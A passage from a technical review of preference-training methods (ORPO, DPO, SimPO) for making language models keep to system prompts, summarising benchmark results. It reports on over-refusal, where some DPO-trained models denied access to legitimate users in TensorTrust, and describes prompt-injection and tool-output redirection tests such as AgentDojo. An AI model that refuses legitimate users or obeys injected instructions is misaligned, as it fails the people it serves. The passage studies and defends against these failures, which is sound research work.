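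Errors in the labels may explain this. Suppose a judge gets 6% of its verdicts wrong, and the errors are independent. A pair that differs in a single constraint depends on two verdicts, one for each reply, so in about 12% of such pairs the labeled difference is either absent or reversed. If the replies differ in three constraints, the chance that all three differences are wrong is about 0.2%. Where code can check the rule, single-constraint pairs lose this disadvantage and may be the better choice.

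Adding more pairs of the same kind barely improved the results. With RPO, 70.9% of replies satisfied the whole system prompt after training on 5,000 pairs, 69.8% after 15,000 and 71.3% after 20,000. With DPO, the share stayed between 66.7% and 67.6% over the same range. RPO with 5,000 pairs did better than DPO with 20,000, so a developer with a fixed budget would gain more from repairing the prompts in a few thousand pairs than from collecting thousands more.

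## Does ORPO work better than DPO and similar objectives?

There is no good evidence that ORPO produces better models than DPO, and some evidence that it does worse when the starting model is already a finished chat model. ORPO is more convenient because it can bring a base model to a similar standard in a single training run. In the most direct comparison on system prompts, the two methods scored almost the same.

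ORPO is hard to compare with DPO and similar objectives because the methods differ in several ways at once. Developers usually start ORPO from a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to answer as an assistant, and DPO from a model that has already been through SFT. SimPO, which appeared later in 2024 than ORPO, shares features with both.

| | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
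| Usual starting model | Base model | Model after SFT | Model after SFT |
| Frozen reference model | No | Yes | No |
| SFT term on the chosen reply | Yes | No | No |
| Measure of a reply's probability | Average per token | Sum over tokens | Average per token |

The SimPO loss, as Zhao and colleagues set it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_w\mid s,x)-\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_l\mid s,x)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

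where $\bar{\ell}_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token, $\beta$ scales the difference between the two replies, and $\gamma$ is a margin that the chosen reply has to lead by. For the two replies in the worked example for ORPO, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss falls from 1.62 before training to 0.31 afterwards.

### What the frozen copy does

The DPO loss keeps the model close to its reference model only indirectly. For each pair, the frozen reference model contributes one fixed number, the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities before training, and DPO measures progress from that gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's influence on the weights drops to about a tenth of its initial strength once the gap has widened by 30 units of log-probability, and the pair has little effect after that. No term in the loss measures how far the model has drifted on any other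 reply.

DPO measures change from the starting model, which is a drawback for system prompts because the rejected reply is often what the model would write by default. Suppose that before training, Llama's log-probability for its own email to Tim Cook is 50 units higher than for GPT-4o's polite refusal. If training narrows this gap to 20 units, the DPO loss on the pair is only 0.05, although the email is still hundreds of millions of times more likely than the refusal. ORPO and SimPO don't subtract the starting gap, so they keep raising the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's until the chosen reply is more probable per token.

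One benefit of the frozen copy is that DPO penalises a model for losing its initial responsiveness to the system prompt, as the calculation for reversed pairs showed. The lack of this penalty in ORPO and SimPO matters little for a base model, which has hardly any responsiveness to lose, and more for a chat model that already follows most system prompts.

Zhao and colleagues show that SimPO is equivalent to a length-normalised DPO whose reference is an imaginary model that prefers every chosen reply by the same amount per token. On reversed pairs, this imaginary model follows the system prompt perfectly, because its preference changes whenever the system prompt does. The trained model must prefer the chosen replies even more strongly to get a low loss. A model that ignores the system prompt therefore can't get its average SimPO loss below $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, which is 1.31 when $\gamma =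 1$, compared with 0.69 for the same model under DPO.

### A direct test on system prompts

In May 2024, Lee and colleagues used the Multifaceted Collection, their dataset of replies written for different system prompts, to train versions of Mistral 7B with SFT, DPO and ORPO. They call the resulting models Janus. They tested the models on 315 user instructions from five existing benchmarks, each paired with about three new system prompts, for 921 combinations in all. GPT-4 Turbo scored every reply from 1 to 5 on four criteria written for that system prompt, and the final scores are averages of three rounds.

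| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral's own | 3.93 |
| Janus* | SFT on 66,000 replies, four passes | 4.14 |
| Janus | SFT on 197,000 replies, four passes | 4.17 |
| Janus+ORPO | ORPO on 66,000 pairs, one pass | 4.18 |
| Janus+DPO | Janus*, then DPO on 66,000 pairs, two passes | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI's own | 4.35 |

The paper doesn't state whether the ORPO run started from Janus or from the base model. If it started from Janus, ORPO added almost nothing to SFT. If it started from the base model, ORPO matched Janus after a single pass over a third as many good replies. The training instructions in the code released with the paper, *Janus* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), suggest the base model. In those instructions, DPO comes after training Janus*, whereas ORPO is a single command with no SFT run before it. If ORPO did start from the base model,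 the result supports the case for it as a shortcut, but not as a way to get a better model.

DPO's lead of 0.06 over ORPO is too small to rank the two methods. Lee and colleagues give no error bars. If scores for individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is a guess, the difference between two averages over 921 replies has a standard error of about 0.03. That leaves out variation between training runs, and each method seems to have been trained only once. The order also changes with the source of the questions. ORPO beat DPO on Koala and Self-Instruct and lost on AlpacaEval, FLASK and MT-Bench, with the largest gap on MT-Bench (4.00 against 4.21).

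The test is also not very sensitive to the system prompt. When Lee and colleagues withheld the system prompts from Janus at test time, its scores fell only slightly, even though the criteria still described what those prompts asked for. This means a well-written reply can score highly without following the system prompt closely, although they present the result as a sign of robustness. The judge also received a reference answer with each question as an example of a perfect score, but human annotators found that 23.7% of these answers followed the user's instruction but not the system prompt. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 of the original 945 test items.

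A better measure might be how much a model's replies to the same instruction change with the system prompt. Lee and colleagues calculated this for the SFT version of Janus as word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its replies under three system prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. The paper gives no such figures for ORPO or DPO.

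The content of the training data mattered more than the choice of loss. In an ablation with SFT, Lee and colleagues varied whether the model saw a system prompt in training and whether the replies were written to fit one.

| System prompt in training | Replies in training | Score on the 921 test items | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
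| None | Written for specific system prompts | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Specific | Written for those system prompts | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Giving the model the system prompt each reply was written for raised the score by 0.16, more than twice the gap between ORPO and DPO. Without the prompts, the model gets three different replies to the same instruction and nothing that explains the difference. A generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" did no better than no prompt.

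### Choosing the best of 64 replies

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on their pairs and used it to pick the best of 64 replies to each request. This raised Janus*'s score from 4.14 to 4.28, slightly more than DPO, which had raised it to 4.24. Combining the two raised it to 4.31. Janus* could therefore already write better replies than it usually did, and DPO achieved about 70% of the gain from picking the best of 64, without requiring 64 replies to be generated and scored for each request.

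The comparison isn't exact, because after the system prompt pairs the reward model was also trained on a similar number of general pairs, most of them from HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues added these because, in trials with PPO, they stopped the reward model from favouring replies that simply paraphrased the system prompt. A chat model trained directly on the system prompt pairs could learn the same shortcut whichever loss is used, since a reply that repeats the words of its own system prompt is easy to tell from one written for another prompt. ORPO and DPO models would be worth checking for replies that announce the persona but don't act on it.

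### The comparison in the ORPO paper

The strongest results for ORPO come from Hong and colleagues, who tested general chat quality and did not vary the system prompts. They trained three sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta, on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They then used a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same data, to determine which model's replies were better. The table gives the share of comparisons ORPO won against DPO.

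| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO's advantage grows with model size. Their table shows this clearly, but only for three small models, which is weak evidence about larger ones. The standard deviations they report, all below one point, come from repeating the sampling three times and don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

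They also trained Phi-2 on UltraFeedback and tested it on two versions of AlpacaEval. The first compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the second compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's. For Mistral 7B, they compared ORPO with Zephyr, a public model that Hugging Face trained with SFT on a separate set of conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
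|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

On Phi-2, ORPO scores more than 20 points higher than DPO on the first test. On Mistral, where someone else had built the DPO model, the results are about even. With the original data, ORPO is behind on one test and ahead by 0.3 points on the other, which is well within the standard error of about 1 point.

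The quality of the SFT stage probably explains much of this contrast. Hong and colleagues gave Phi-2 one pass of SFT before DPO, but allowed ORPO, which does its own SFT, up to ten. More passes of DPO would probably not have helped, since the loss on held-out data usually rose by the third pass. But DPO can't do much for a model that has barely learned to answer questions. On Llama 2 7B, the same recipe produced SFT and DPO models whose output Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They count this in ORPO's favour, and it does show that ORPO depends less on a good SFT stage, but it is little evidence of how DPO performs after a good one.

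The Mistral result is still useful to a developer with limited data. ORPO matched Zephyr using only UltraFeedback, without the separate conversations that Zephyr needed for SFT.

Hong and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 160 questions and measured how similar the replies were. ORPO models gave more similar replies to the same question than DPO models did, and more varied replies to different questions. The average similarity across questions was 0.52 for Phi-2 with ORPO and 0.60 with DPO. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO makes replies more specific to the instruction. This looks relevant to system prompts, because a developer would want such replies from a model that has to switch between configurations. But the DPO models in this comparison are the weak Phi-2 and the failed Llama 2, and poor replies can resemble each other simply because they are poor. The experiment needs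 repeating with a competent DPO model.

### Starting from a finished chat model

Zhao and colleagues tested the opposite case in October 2024, starting every method from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model generated five replies to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. Each method was trained for one pass through the data. The table compares the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of ORPO and CPO, given earlier, with those of DPO and SimPO.

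| Training | Frozen copy | SFT term | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 22.9% |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 22.9% |
| CPO | No | Yes | 31.9% |
| DPO | Yes | No | 38.0% |
| SimPO | No | No | 48.0% |

ORPO left the score almost unchanged from the untrained model's. This may mean that the settings were too weak to have an effect, and a better-tuned run might have done more. There is also reason to expect little from ORPO here, because the chosen replies were the model's own. The SFT term, which makes up nearly all of the loss at a small $\lambda$, therefore mostly trained the model to write what it could already write.

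The two methods with an SFT term came last, and another experiment also suggests that the term hurts performance. When Zhao and colleagues added an SFT term to a length-normalised version of DPO, its win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama 3 70B. Gorbatovski and colleagues similarly found that, after a separate SFT stage, ORPO's penalty worked better without the SFT term. The term seems to help while a model is learning to answer but hinder it afterwards.

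SimPO's 10-point lead over DPO shows that a model can do well without a frozen copy, at least on general chat. The lead shrank to 48.4% for SimPO against 43.7% for DPO when Zhao and colleagues trained for three passes and tuned both methods further. They also tried a compromise between the real frozen copy and SimPO's imaginary one. In their final method, this compromise raised the win rate from 50.5% to 51.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but lowered it from 64.6% to 63.9% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, so it isn't clear that the real copy helped.

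### SimPO on system prompts

The ranking of SimPO and DPO was reversed on system prompts, where DPO did better. Mu and colleagues compared the two in February 2025 on four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, after SFT on a data mixture that included realistic system prompts. They used about 30,000 preference pairs, a third each from RealGuardrails, the Multifaceted Collection and Tulu 3's Persona IF. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which worked for DPO, SimPO's training was unstable and the resulting models were markedly worse. At a tenth of that rate, SimPO consistently improved on SFT, but much less than DPO did. They did not test ORPO.

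Mu and colleagues suggest that SimPO was unstable because it has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. This is plausible, though DPO's loss has no separate penalty either. Instead, DPO sets a target for each pair that depends on the starting model. SimPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes hardest on the pairs the starting model ranks most wrongly. Stronger models wrote most of the chosen replies in this data, and the model in training may have assigned many of them low probability. Zhao and colleagues used replies from the model itself, so the starting gaps in probability between chosen and rejected replies should be smaller.

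Length normalisation may be another reason, since it gives little weight to rules that concern only a few words. In the earlier example of a five-token violation, the widened gap adds 1 inside DPO's sigmoid with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.1 inside SimPO's with $\beta = 2$. AlpacaEval 2 rewards overall quality and corrects for length, which should suit SimPO. ORPO also averages over the reply and lacks a frozen copy, so SimPO's result is a reason for caution about ORPO. ORPO has an SFT term to steady it, but these experiments don't show whether that would be enough.

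Differences in learning rate complicate all these comparisons. Mu and colleagues ran DPO at $10^{-5}$, Hong and colleagues at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and Lee and colleagues at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A method can easily look worse than another because its learning rate was unsuitable.

### When the chosen reply becomes less likely too

As noted earlier, DPO's loss can fall while both replies become less probable. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the established name for this weakness, likelihood displacement, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the polite refusal by 5 and lowers that of the email to Tim Cook by 5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. It would fall by the same amount if the log-probability of the refusal dropped by 5 and that of the email by 15, even though the refusal would then be about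 150 times less likely than before training.

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability that both replies lose goes to replies outside the pair. Some of these may be equally good refusals in different words. But the model might also start explaining how to cancel an Apple TV subscription, which breaks the system prompt in a way the pair didn't cover.

It may seem odd that the chosen reply can fall at all, since every one of these losses pushes it up. The cause is that the same weights produce both replies, so pushing one down can drag the other with it. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities, and let $a$ be the strength of the upward push on the chosen reply and $b$ that of the downward push on the rejected one. After one small training step on a single pair, the chosen reply becomes less likely if

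$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} \;>\; \frac{a}{b}$$

The left side measures how strongly changing the rejected reply's probability also changes the chosen reply's. It exceeds 1 only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected reply's gradient is larger. This can happen when the replies share much of their text and the rejected one contains words to which the model assigns low probability.

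For DPO, $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the threshold is 1. The same holds for SimPO if the replies have the same length. ORPO's SFT term adds only to the upward push, which raises the threshold. With the numbers from the worked example before training, the threshold is about 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$, 2.8 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.8 when $\lambda = 1$. An SFT term makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out. This agrees with the ablation on Mistral 7B, in which the chosen replies became less probable only at $\lambda = 1$. Real training involves many pairs that affect one another, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.

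Preventing displacement is not always desirable. Viano and colleagues point out that a pair shows which reply is better but not whether either is good. The model should learn to imitate both replies if both are good, and to avoid both if both are bad. A loss that widens the gap between their probabilities is justified only when one is good and the other is bad. A developer can't tell from the pair alone whether a fall in the chosen reply's probability is a problem.

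To address this, they add ratings. In their main method, RDPO, the loss requires a wider gap between two replies when the replies' ratings are further apart. Averaged over three starting models, RDPO had a higher win rate on general chat benchmarks than DPO or SimPO. The margin that Huang, Lin and colleagues use in RPO works similarly. But a difference in ratings doesn't distinguish two good replies from two bad ones, and with either method the loss can fall while both replies become less likely.

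System prompts make this easier to fix, because a judge or code can check each reply against each rule. A developer using ORPO could apply the SFT term only where the chosen reply follows every rule. If the chosen reply is just the less bad of the two, the SFT term will train the model to reproduce that reply's violations.

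## How much do pairs add to training on good replies alone?

In the most thorough public experiment on system prompts, adding DPO after SFT raised scores by roughly 15 to 40 points on three benchmarks but had no consistent effect on two others, which consist largely of attacks. Mu and colleagues ran this experiment for RealGuardrails, their February 2025 benchmark and training set. The size of the gain matters because every pair requires a second, worse reply, which SFT doesn't need. Here too, nearly all the evidence comes from DPO, not ORPO.

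### What the tests measure

Mu and colleagues held back 14 of their real system prompts for testing and added a rule to each telling the model to stay on task. They wrote 239 test cases for these prompts by hand. Some user messages fit the system prompt and others plainly conflict with it, like the request about Apple TV, but none uses tricks such as encoded text. About half of the cases also add a list of banned words to the system prompt.

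Another 504 cases test whether the model can be distracted from its job. Each fills the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation, and the model then either continues the pattern or returns to its job. GPT-4o graded the replies as pass or fail, using the judge prompts whose verdicts had matched the researchers' 94% of the time.

They also adapted three existing benchmarks. S-RuLES sets rules for simple games and security tasks, such as revealing a key to only one of four users. The user then tries to get the model to break the rules. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players defend and attack a password check. It also tests whether the model still grants access to someone who gives the correct code. S-IFEval moves IFEval's checkable constraints into the system prompt and leaves the task in the user's message.

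### From plain SFT to DPO

The baseline is SFT on about 150,000 examples with generic system prompts, such as "You are an AI assistant". SFT+ uses a better mixture of the same size, drawn from eight sources that include 18,497 RealGuardrails conversations, attempted prompt injections (text that tries to insert new instructions), and refusals of harmful requests. The last stage is DPO on about 30,000 pairs. The rejected replies come from a weaker model, or from a model given a different system prompt or looser constraints.

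The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, starting from the base model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT+ | SFT+, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 38.9 (33.1–45.2) | 46.0 (39.7–52.7) | 64.9 (58.6–70.7) |
| Distractors | 21.2 (17.9–24.8) | 24.6 (21.0–28.4) | 66.7 (62.5–70.8) |
| S-RuLES | 62.9 (60.6–65.2) | 72.9 (70.7–75.2) | 72.7 (70.4–75.1) |
| TensorTrust | 65.7 (61.9–69.4) | 73.1 (69.3–76.8) | 77.1 (73.2–80.9) |
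| S-IFEval | 52.1 (47.7–56.6) | 59.4 (54.9–63.8) | 77.9 (74.0–81.7) |

Better SFT data raised scores by 3 to 10 points on every benchmark. DPO then added 42 points on distractors and about 19 each on the handwritten tests and S-IFEval, but nothing on S-RuLES. The 4 points it added on TensorTrust could be noise.

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they assume the test cases are independent, although the 743 RealGuardrails cases share just 14 system prompts. They also leave out variation between training runs. But the large gains recurred on three other base models, where DPO added 15 to 43 points on the same three benchmarks. DPO's effect ranged from −7 to +2 points on S-RuLES and from −9 to +10 on TensorTrust.

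The TensorTrust average also obscures a drop in access for legitimate users. After DPO, Llama 3.2 3B resisted 73.9% of attempts to obtain access without the code, up from 37.6%, but it granted access to people with the correct code only 65.7% of the time, down from 92.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B also resisted more attempts, while its rate for legitimate users fell from 84.5% to 49.0%. Part of the apparent security therefore comes from over-refusal, meaning that the models became less likely to write "Access Granted" to anyone. Llama 3 8B showed little of this, as its rate for legitimate users fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%.

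### Starting from a finished chat model

Mu and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's training, and trained it further with SFT+ alone, with DPO alone and with both. Comparing the three makes it easier to see what each stage contributes.

| Benchmark | As released | SFT+ only | DPO only | SFT+, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 47.3 (41.0–53.6) | 50.6 (44.4–56.9) | 72.0 (66.1–77.8) | 66.9 (61.1–72.8) |
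| Distractors | 61.9 (57.7–66.1) | 29.2 (25.2–33.1) | 83.3 (80.0–86.5) | 81.0 (77.4–84.3) |
| S-RuLES | 54.9 (52.1–57.6) | 78.7 (76.4–80.8) | 58.0 (55.2–60.7) | 83.2 (81.3–85.2) |
| TensorTrust | 55.5 (51.1–60.0) | 77.1 (73.5–80.6) | 46.9 (42.7–51.1) | 78.5 (74.6–82.3) |
| S-IFEval | 66.2 (61.7–70.4) | 64.3 (59.8–68.5) | 77.0 (73.2–80.6) | 83.8 (80.4–87.2) |

SFT on good replies (SFT+) and DPO improved almost entirely different things. SFT+ cut the model's resistance to distractors by more than half, while DPO alone raised it by 21 points. On the two benchmarks built around attacks, S-RuLES and TensorTrust, SFT+ raised scores by more than 20 points each. DPO alone had little effect on the S-RuLES score and lowered the TensorTrust score.

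The training data probably explains much of this split. SFT+ contains 12,541 examples of attempted prompt injection, and the preference pairs draw on no comparable source. *SecAlign* (2024) shows that pairs can teach resistance to attacks when the data is about attacks. After its preference training, the strongest prompt injections, which an algorithm had optimised against the model, succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ, an earlier defence based on SFT.

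Developers often run ORPO as a single stage on pairs, without an earlier SFT stage. If the pairs leave out attacks, a developer would have to either write pairs for them, including the rejected replies, or add SFT examples that have only a good reply.

After both stages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all five benchmarks, though by only 2.5 points on the handwritten tests. Training slightly reduced general knowledge, mostly because of SFT+. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the released model scored 68.0, the SFT+ model 65.9 and the model trained with DPO alone 67.5.

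### Did DPO make the model a safer agent?

Mu and colleagues also ran this model on AgentDojo, where it has to complete tasks using tools that can return text meant to redirect it. They used only the easiest tasks.

| Model | User tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 24.85% | 4.24% |
| SFT+ | 31.82% | 0.91% |
| SFT+, then DPO | 28.18% | 0.00% |

The paper describes DPO as trading a small loss of usefulness for a small gain in security, but neither change is clearly larger than the noise. The percentages are consistent with 330 cases, so DPO lowered completed tasks from 105 to 93 and successful attacks from 3 to 0. The difference of 12 tasks is about one standard error. If the two models were equally vulnerable, all three successful attacks would hit the SFT+ model by chance about one time in eight.

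The improvement from SFT+ is easier to believe, at least for security. It reduced the number of successful attacks from 14 to 3.

### Why would bad examples help?

Mu and colleagues suggest that negative examples work well here because guardrails generally have clear right and wrong answers. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Let $V$ be the set of all replies that break a given rule, and $\pi_\theta(V\mid s,x)$ the total probability that the model gives to them. Then

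$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(V\mid s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)\;\big|\;y\in V\,\big]$$

The right side is the average gradient over rule-breaking replies the model itself writes. Training that makes such replies less likely therefore lowers, on average, the chance that the model breaks the rule in any wording. SFT has no term that does this. If replies differ only in degree of quality, there is no fixed set $V$ of rule-breaking replies to make less likely.

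Rejected replies lose this advantage if nobody checks that they are bad. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ over replies sampled from the model is zero, because the probabilities add up to one. So if each rejected reply is just a fresh sample from the model in training, the updates that lower the probability of rejected replies largely cancel out. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves a version of this, showing that DPO with fixed chosen replies and rejected replies drawn from the current model is almost the same as SFT on the chosen replies.

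The RealGuardrails pairs avoid this problem because each rejected reply is the worst of three from Mistral 7B. But the calculation assumes that the model being trained, here Llama, wrote the rejected replies. Mistral's violations can substitute for Llama's only to the extent that Llama tends to break rules in similar ways.

This account fits a result in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), where DPO did worse than plain SFT. The study took its rejected replies from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and, when none clearly failed the instruction, used the longest. It notes that a rejected reply may still satisfy part of an instruction. Some of its pairs contained no violation, so the model could learn little from them about the rule and might even learn to avoid correct behaviour.

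### Or is it just more training?

DPO came after SFT+, so the final model also had more training than the SFT+ model. A fair test would be to train another copy of the SFT+ model for the same number of extra steps on the chosen replies alone. Mu and colleagues did not run this control, but several of their other results help answer the question.

The DPO stage made a single pass through 30,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 234 updates, according to normster's *RealGuardrails Models*, the page that accompanies the released weights. One pass of SFT+ at that batch size would take almost 1,200 updates. DPO alone still beat SFT+ alone by 13 to 54 points on three of the five benchmarks, so the amount of training can't explain its lead.

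New good replies don't fully explain the DPO stage's gain either. A third of the pairs come from RealGuardrails, and their chosen replies are the same GPT-4o replies that SFT+ had already used. For these pairs, DPO added only the rejected replies and another pass over the good ones. But training on both kinds of reply isn't enough for a large gain. SimPO used the same pairs with a lower learning rate and raised Llama 3 8B's distractor score only from 24.6 to 28.4.

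The settings may also have mattered. The released model used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the examples above. At that value, a pair keeps affecting training until the gap between the two replies is ten times wider, so DPO could move the model far from its frozen copy.

More evidence comes from a method with no training at all. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

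$$\log \hat p(y_t) = \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y_t\mid s,x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, guidance is the same as ordinary generation. With larger values, the model favours tokens that the system prompt makes more likely. Mu and colleagues also excluded tokens to which the model gave low probability with the prompt present. At the best $\gamma$ for each benchmark, guidance raised the released Llama 3.1 model from 63.3 to 78.8 on distractors and from 66.6 to 77.2 on S-IFEval. That is about three quarters of the gain from DPO alone on distractors and nearly all of it on S-IFEval. On the handwritten tests, guidance gave only about a quarter of DPO's gain.

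Much of DPO's benefit on those two benchmarks may therefore come from making the model use the system prompt more, rather than teaching it how to follow new rules. Consistent with this, guidance added little to the model already trained with SFT+ and DPO.

### Experiments that isolate the bad reply

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control on general tasks in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In one experiment, the model being trained, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote the chosen replies, and a smaller Llama model wrote the rejected ones. They compared DPO on these pairs with SFT on the chosen replies alone, and trained another model with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

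| Training | Average of eight benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT on the chosen replies | 62.7 | 76.3 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| DPO with labels reversed | 63.2 | 78.6 |

Training on the good replies alone did not help, so the gain came from contrasting them with the worse replies. But the improvement over the untrained model averages only 0.4 points, much smaller than the gains in RealGuardrails.

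A toy experiment shows a larger version of the same effect. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per reply. SFT on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen reply had three headings and the rejected reply had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. When both replies had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average. Geng and colleagues count this as evidence that a model can improve beyond the quality of its chosen replies, but it also shows how far DPO can overshoot. The TensorTrust results suggest that a model trained to prefer slightly more cautious replies might likewise become much more cautious than either reply in the pair.

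These experiments probably overstate the advantage of pairs for RealGuardrails, because their chosen replies were no better than what the model could already write. GPT-4o's replies were better, so the model could learn more from SFT on them. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where one pass of SFT on a weaker model's chosen replies made the trained model worse, but one pass on replies from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved it.

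*Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) reports that DPO beat its SFT baseline at following constraints with Llama 3 8B Instruct, especially on IFEval. This and the other results make it likely that the rejected replies caused a good part of the gain in RealGuardrails, but nobody has measured how much.

If so, ORPO may capture less of this gain when $\lambda$ is small, because it then behaves mostly like SFT. A developer who wants to benefit from negative examples should try larger values of $\lambda$, while still logging the probabilities of both replies.

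### Where the trained models still fail

Banned-word lists made the handwritten tests much harder, even for the Llama 3.1 model trained with both SFT+ and DPO. A single banned word fails the whole reply, and the list adds to the rules the model already has to follow. Mu and colleagues suggest that too many rules overwhelm a model's "working memory".

Long conversations also remained a problem. A given trained model generally did worse when distractors were spread over many turns than when the same kind of material was in one message. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 20 made the multi-turn version harder but made little difference in one message. Training may not have solved this because most of the SFT+ data and all the sources of preference pairs consist of single-turn conversations.

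The text adventure stress test, in which pass rates approached zero at 20 rules, covered only models available through an API, so it can't show whether DPO would help. In each run, a fixed user message triggers every rule in turn, and the model passes only if it gets all of them right, so pass rates almost inevitably fall steeply as rules are added. A model that followed each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 12% of conversations with 20 rules. To pass half of them, it would have to follow each rule about 97% of the time.

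### How well do newer models do?

Models from 2026 can follow more rules but still reach a limit. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules that code could check, such as required words, banned words and an exact closing sentence. The rules were in the system prompt for half of the essays and in the user's message for the rest. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

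| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The essays are a different task from the adventure game, so the scores don't precisely measure progress since 2025. They do suggest that adding rules makes each one harder to follow. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 20, it would have satisfied all 40 in about 56% of essays instead of 24%.

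In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations using constraints from real ones and found that models followed the constraints less well as the conversation continued. With several constraints at once, accuracy fell by more than 40%. The constraints came from users, so the result is only indirect evidence about system prompts.

The best models now do very well when a single rule conflicts with a user's request. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations in July 2026. On average, they followed the system prompt in 84.6% of such conflicts. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in 95.6%. Results varied widely with the kind of rule, averaging 97.1% for staying within permitted topics but only 53.2% for a ban on calling any tools.

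*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* reports much lower scores for tasks with images. The top score was 36.2%, as mentioned earlier, but the best open-weight models reached 16.6%, and only 3.6% when the user's instructions conflicted with the system message. Scoring may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks, since McCauley and colleagues check one requirement at a time and don't always require the model to complete the task. A developer comparing a fine-tuned model with current ones therefore needs to run them on the same test, preferably one built from the system prompts the product will use.

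## How do pairs teach a model to keep to the system prompt when the user contradicts it?

Researchers build pairs from conversations in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. The chosen reply follows the system prompt, and the rejected reply follows the user. Training on these pairs with DPO makes models much better at resisting such requests. It can also make them refuse requests that don't conflict with the system prompt, so the training data needs to include those too.

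### Which instruction should prevail?

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of text in a conversation by how much a model should trust them. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then text from tools, such as web pages. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. The paper compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

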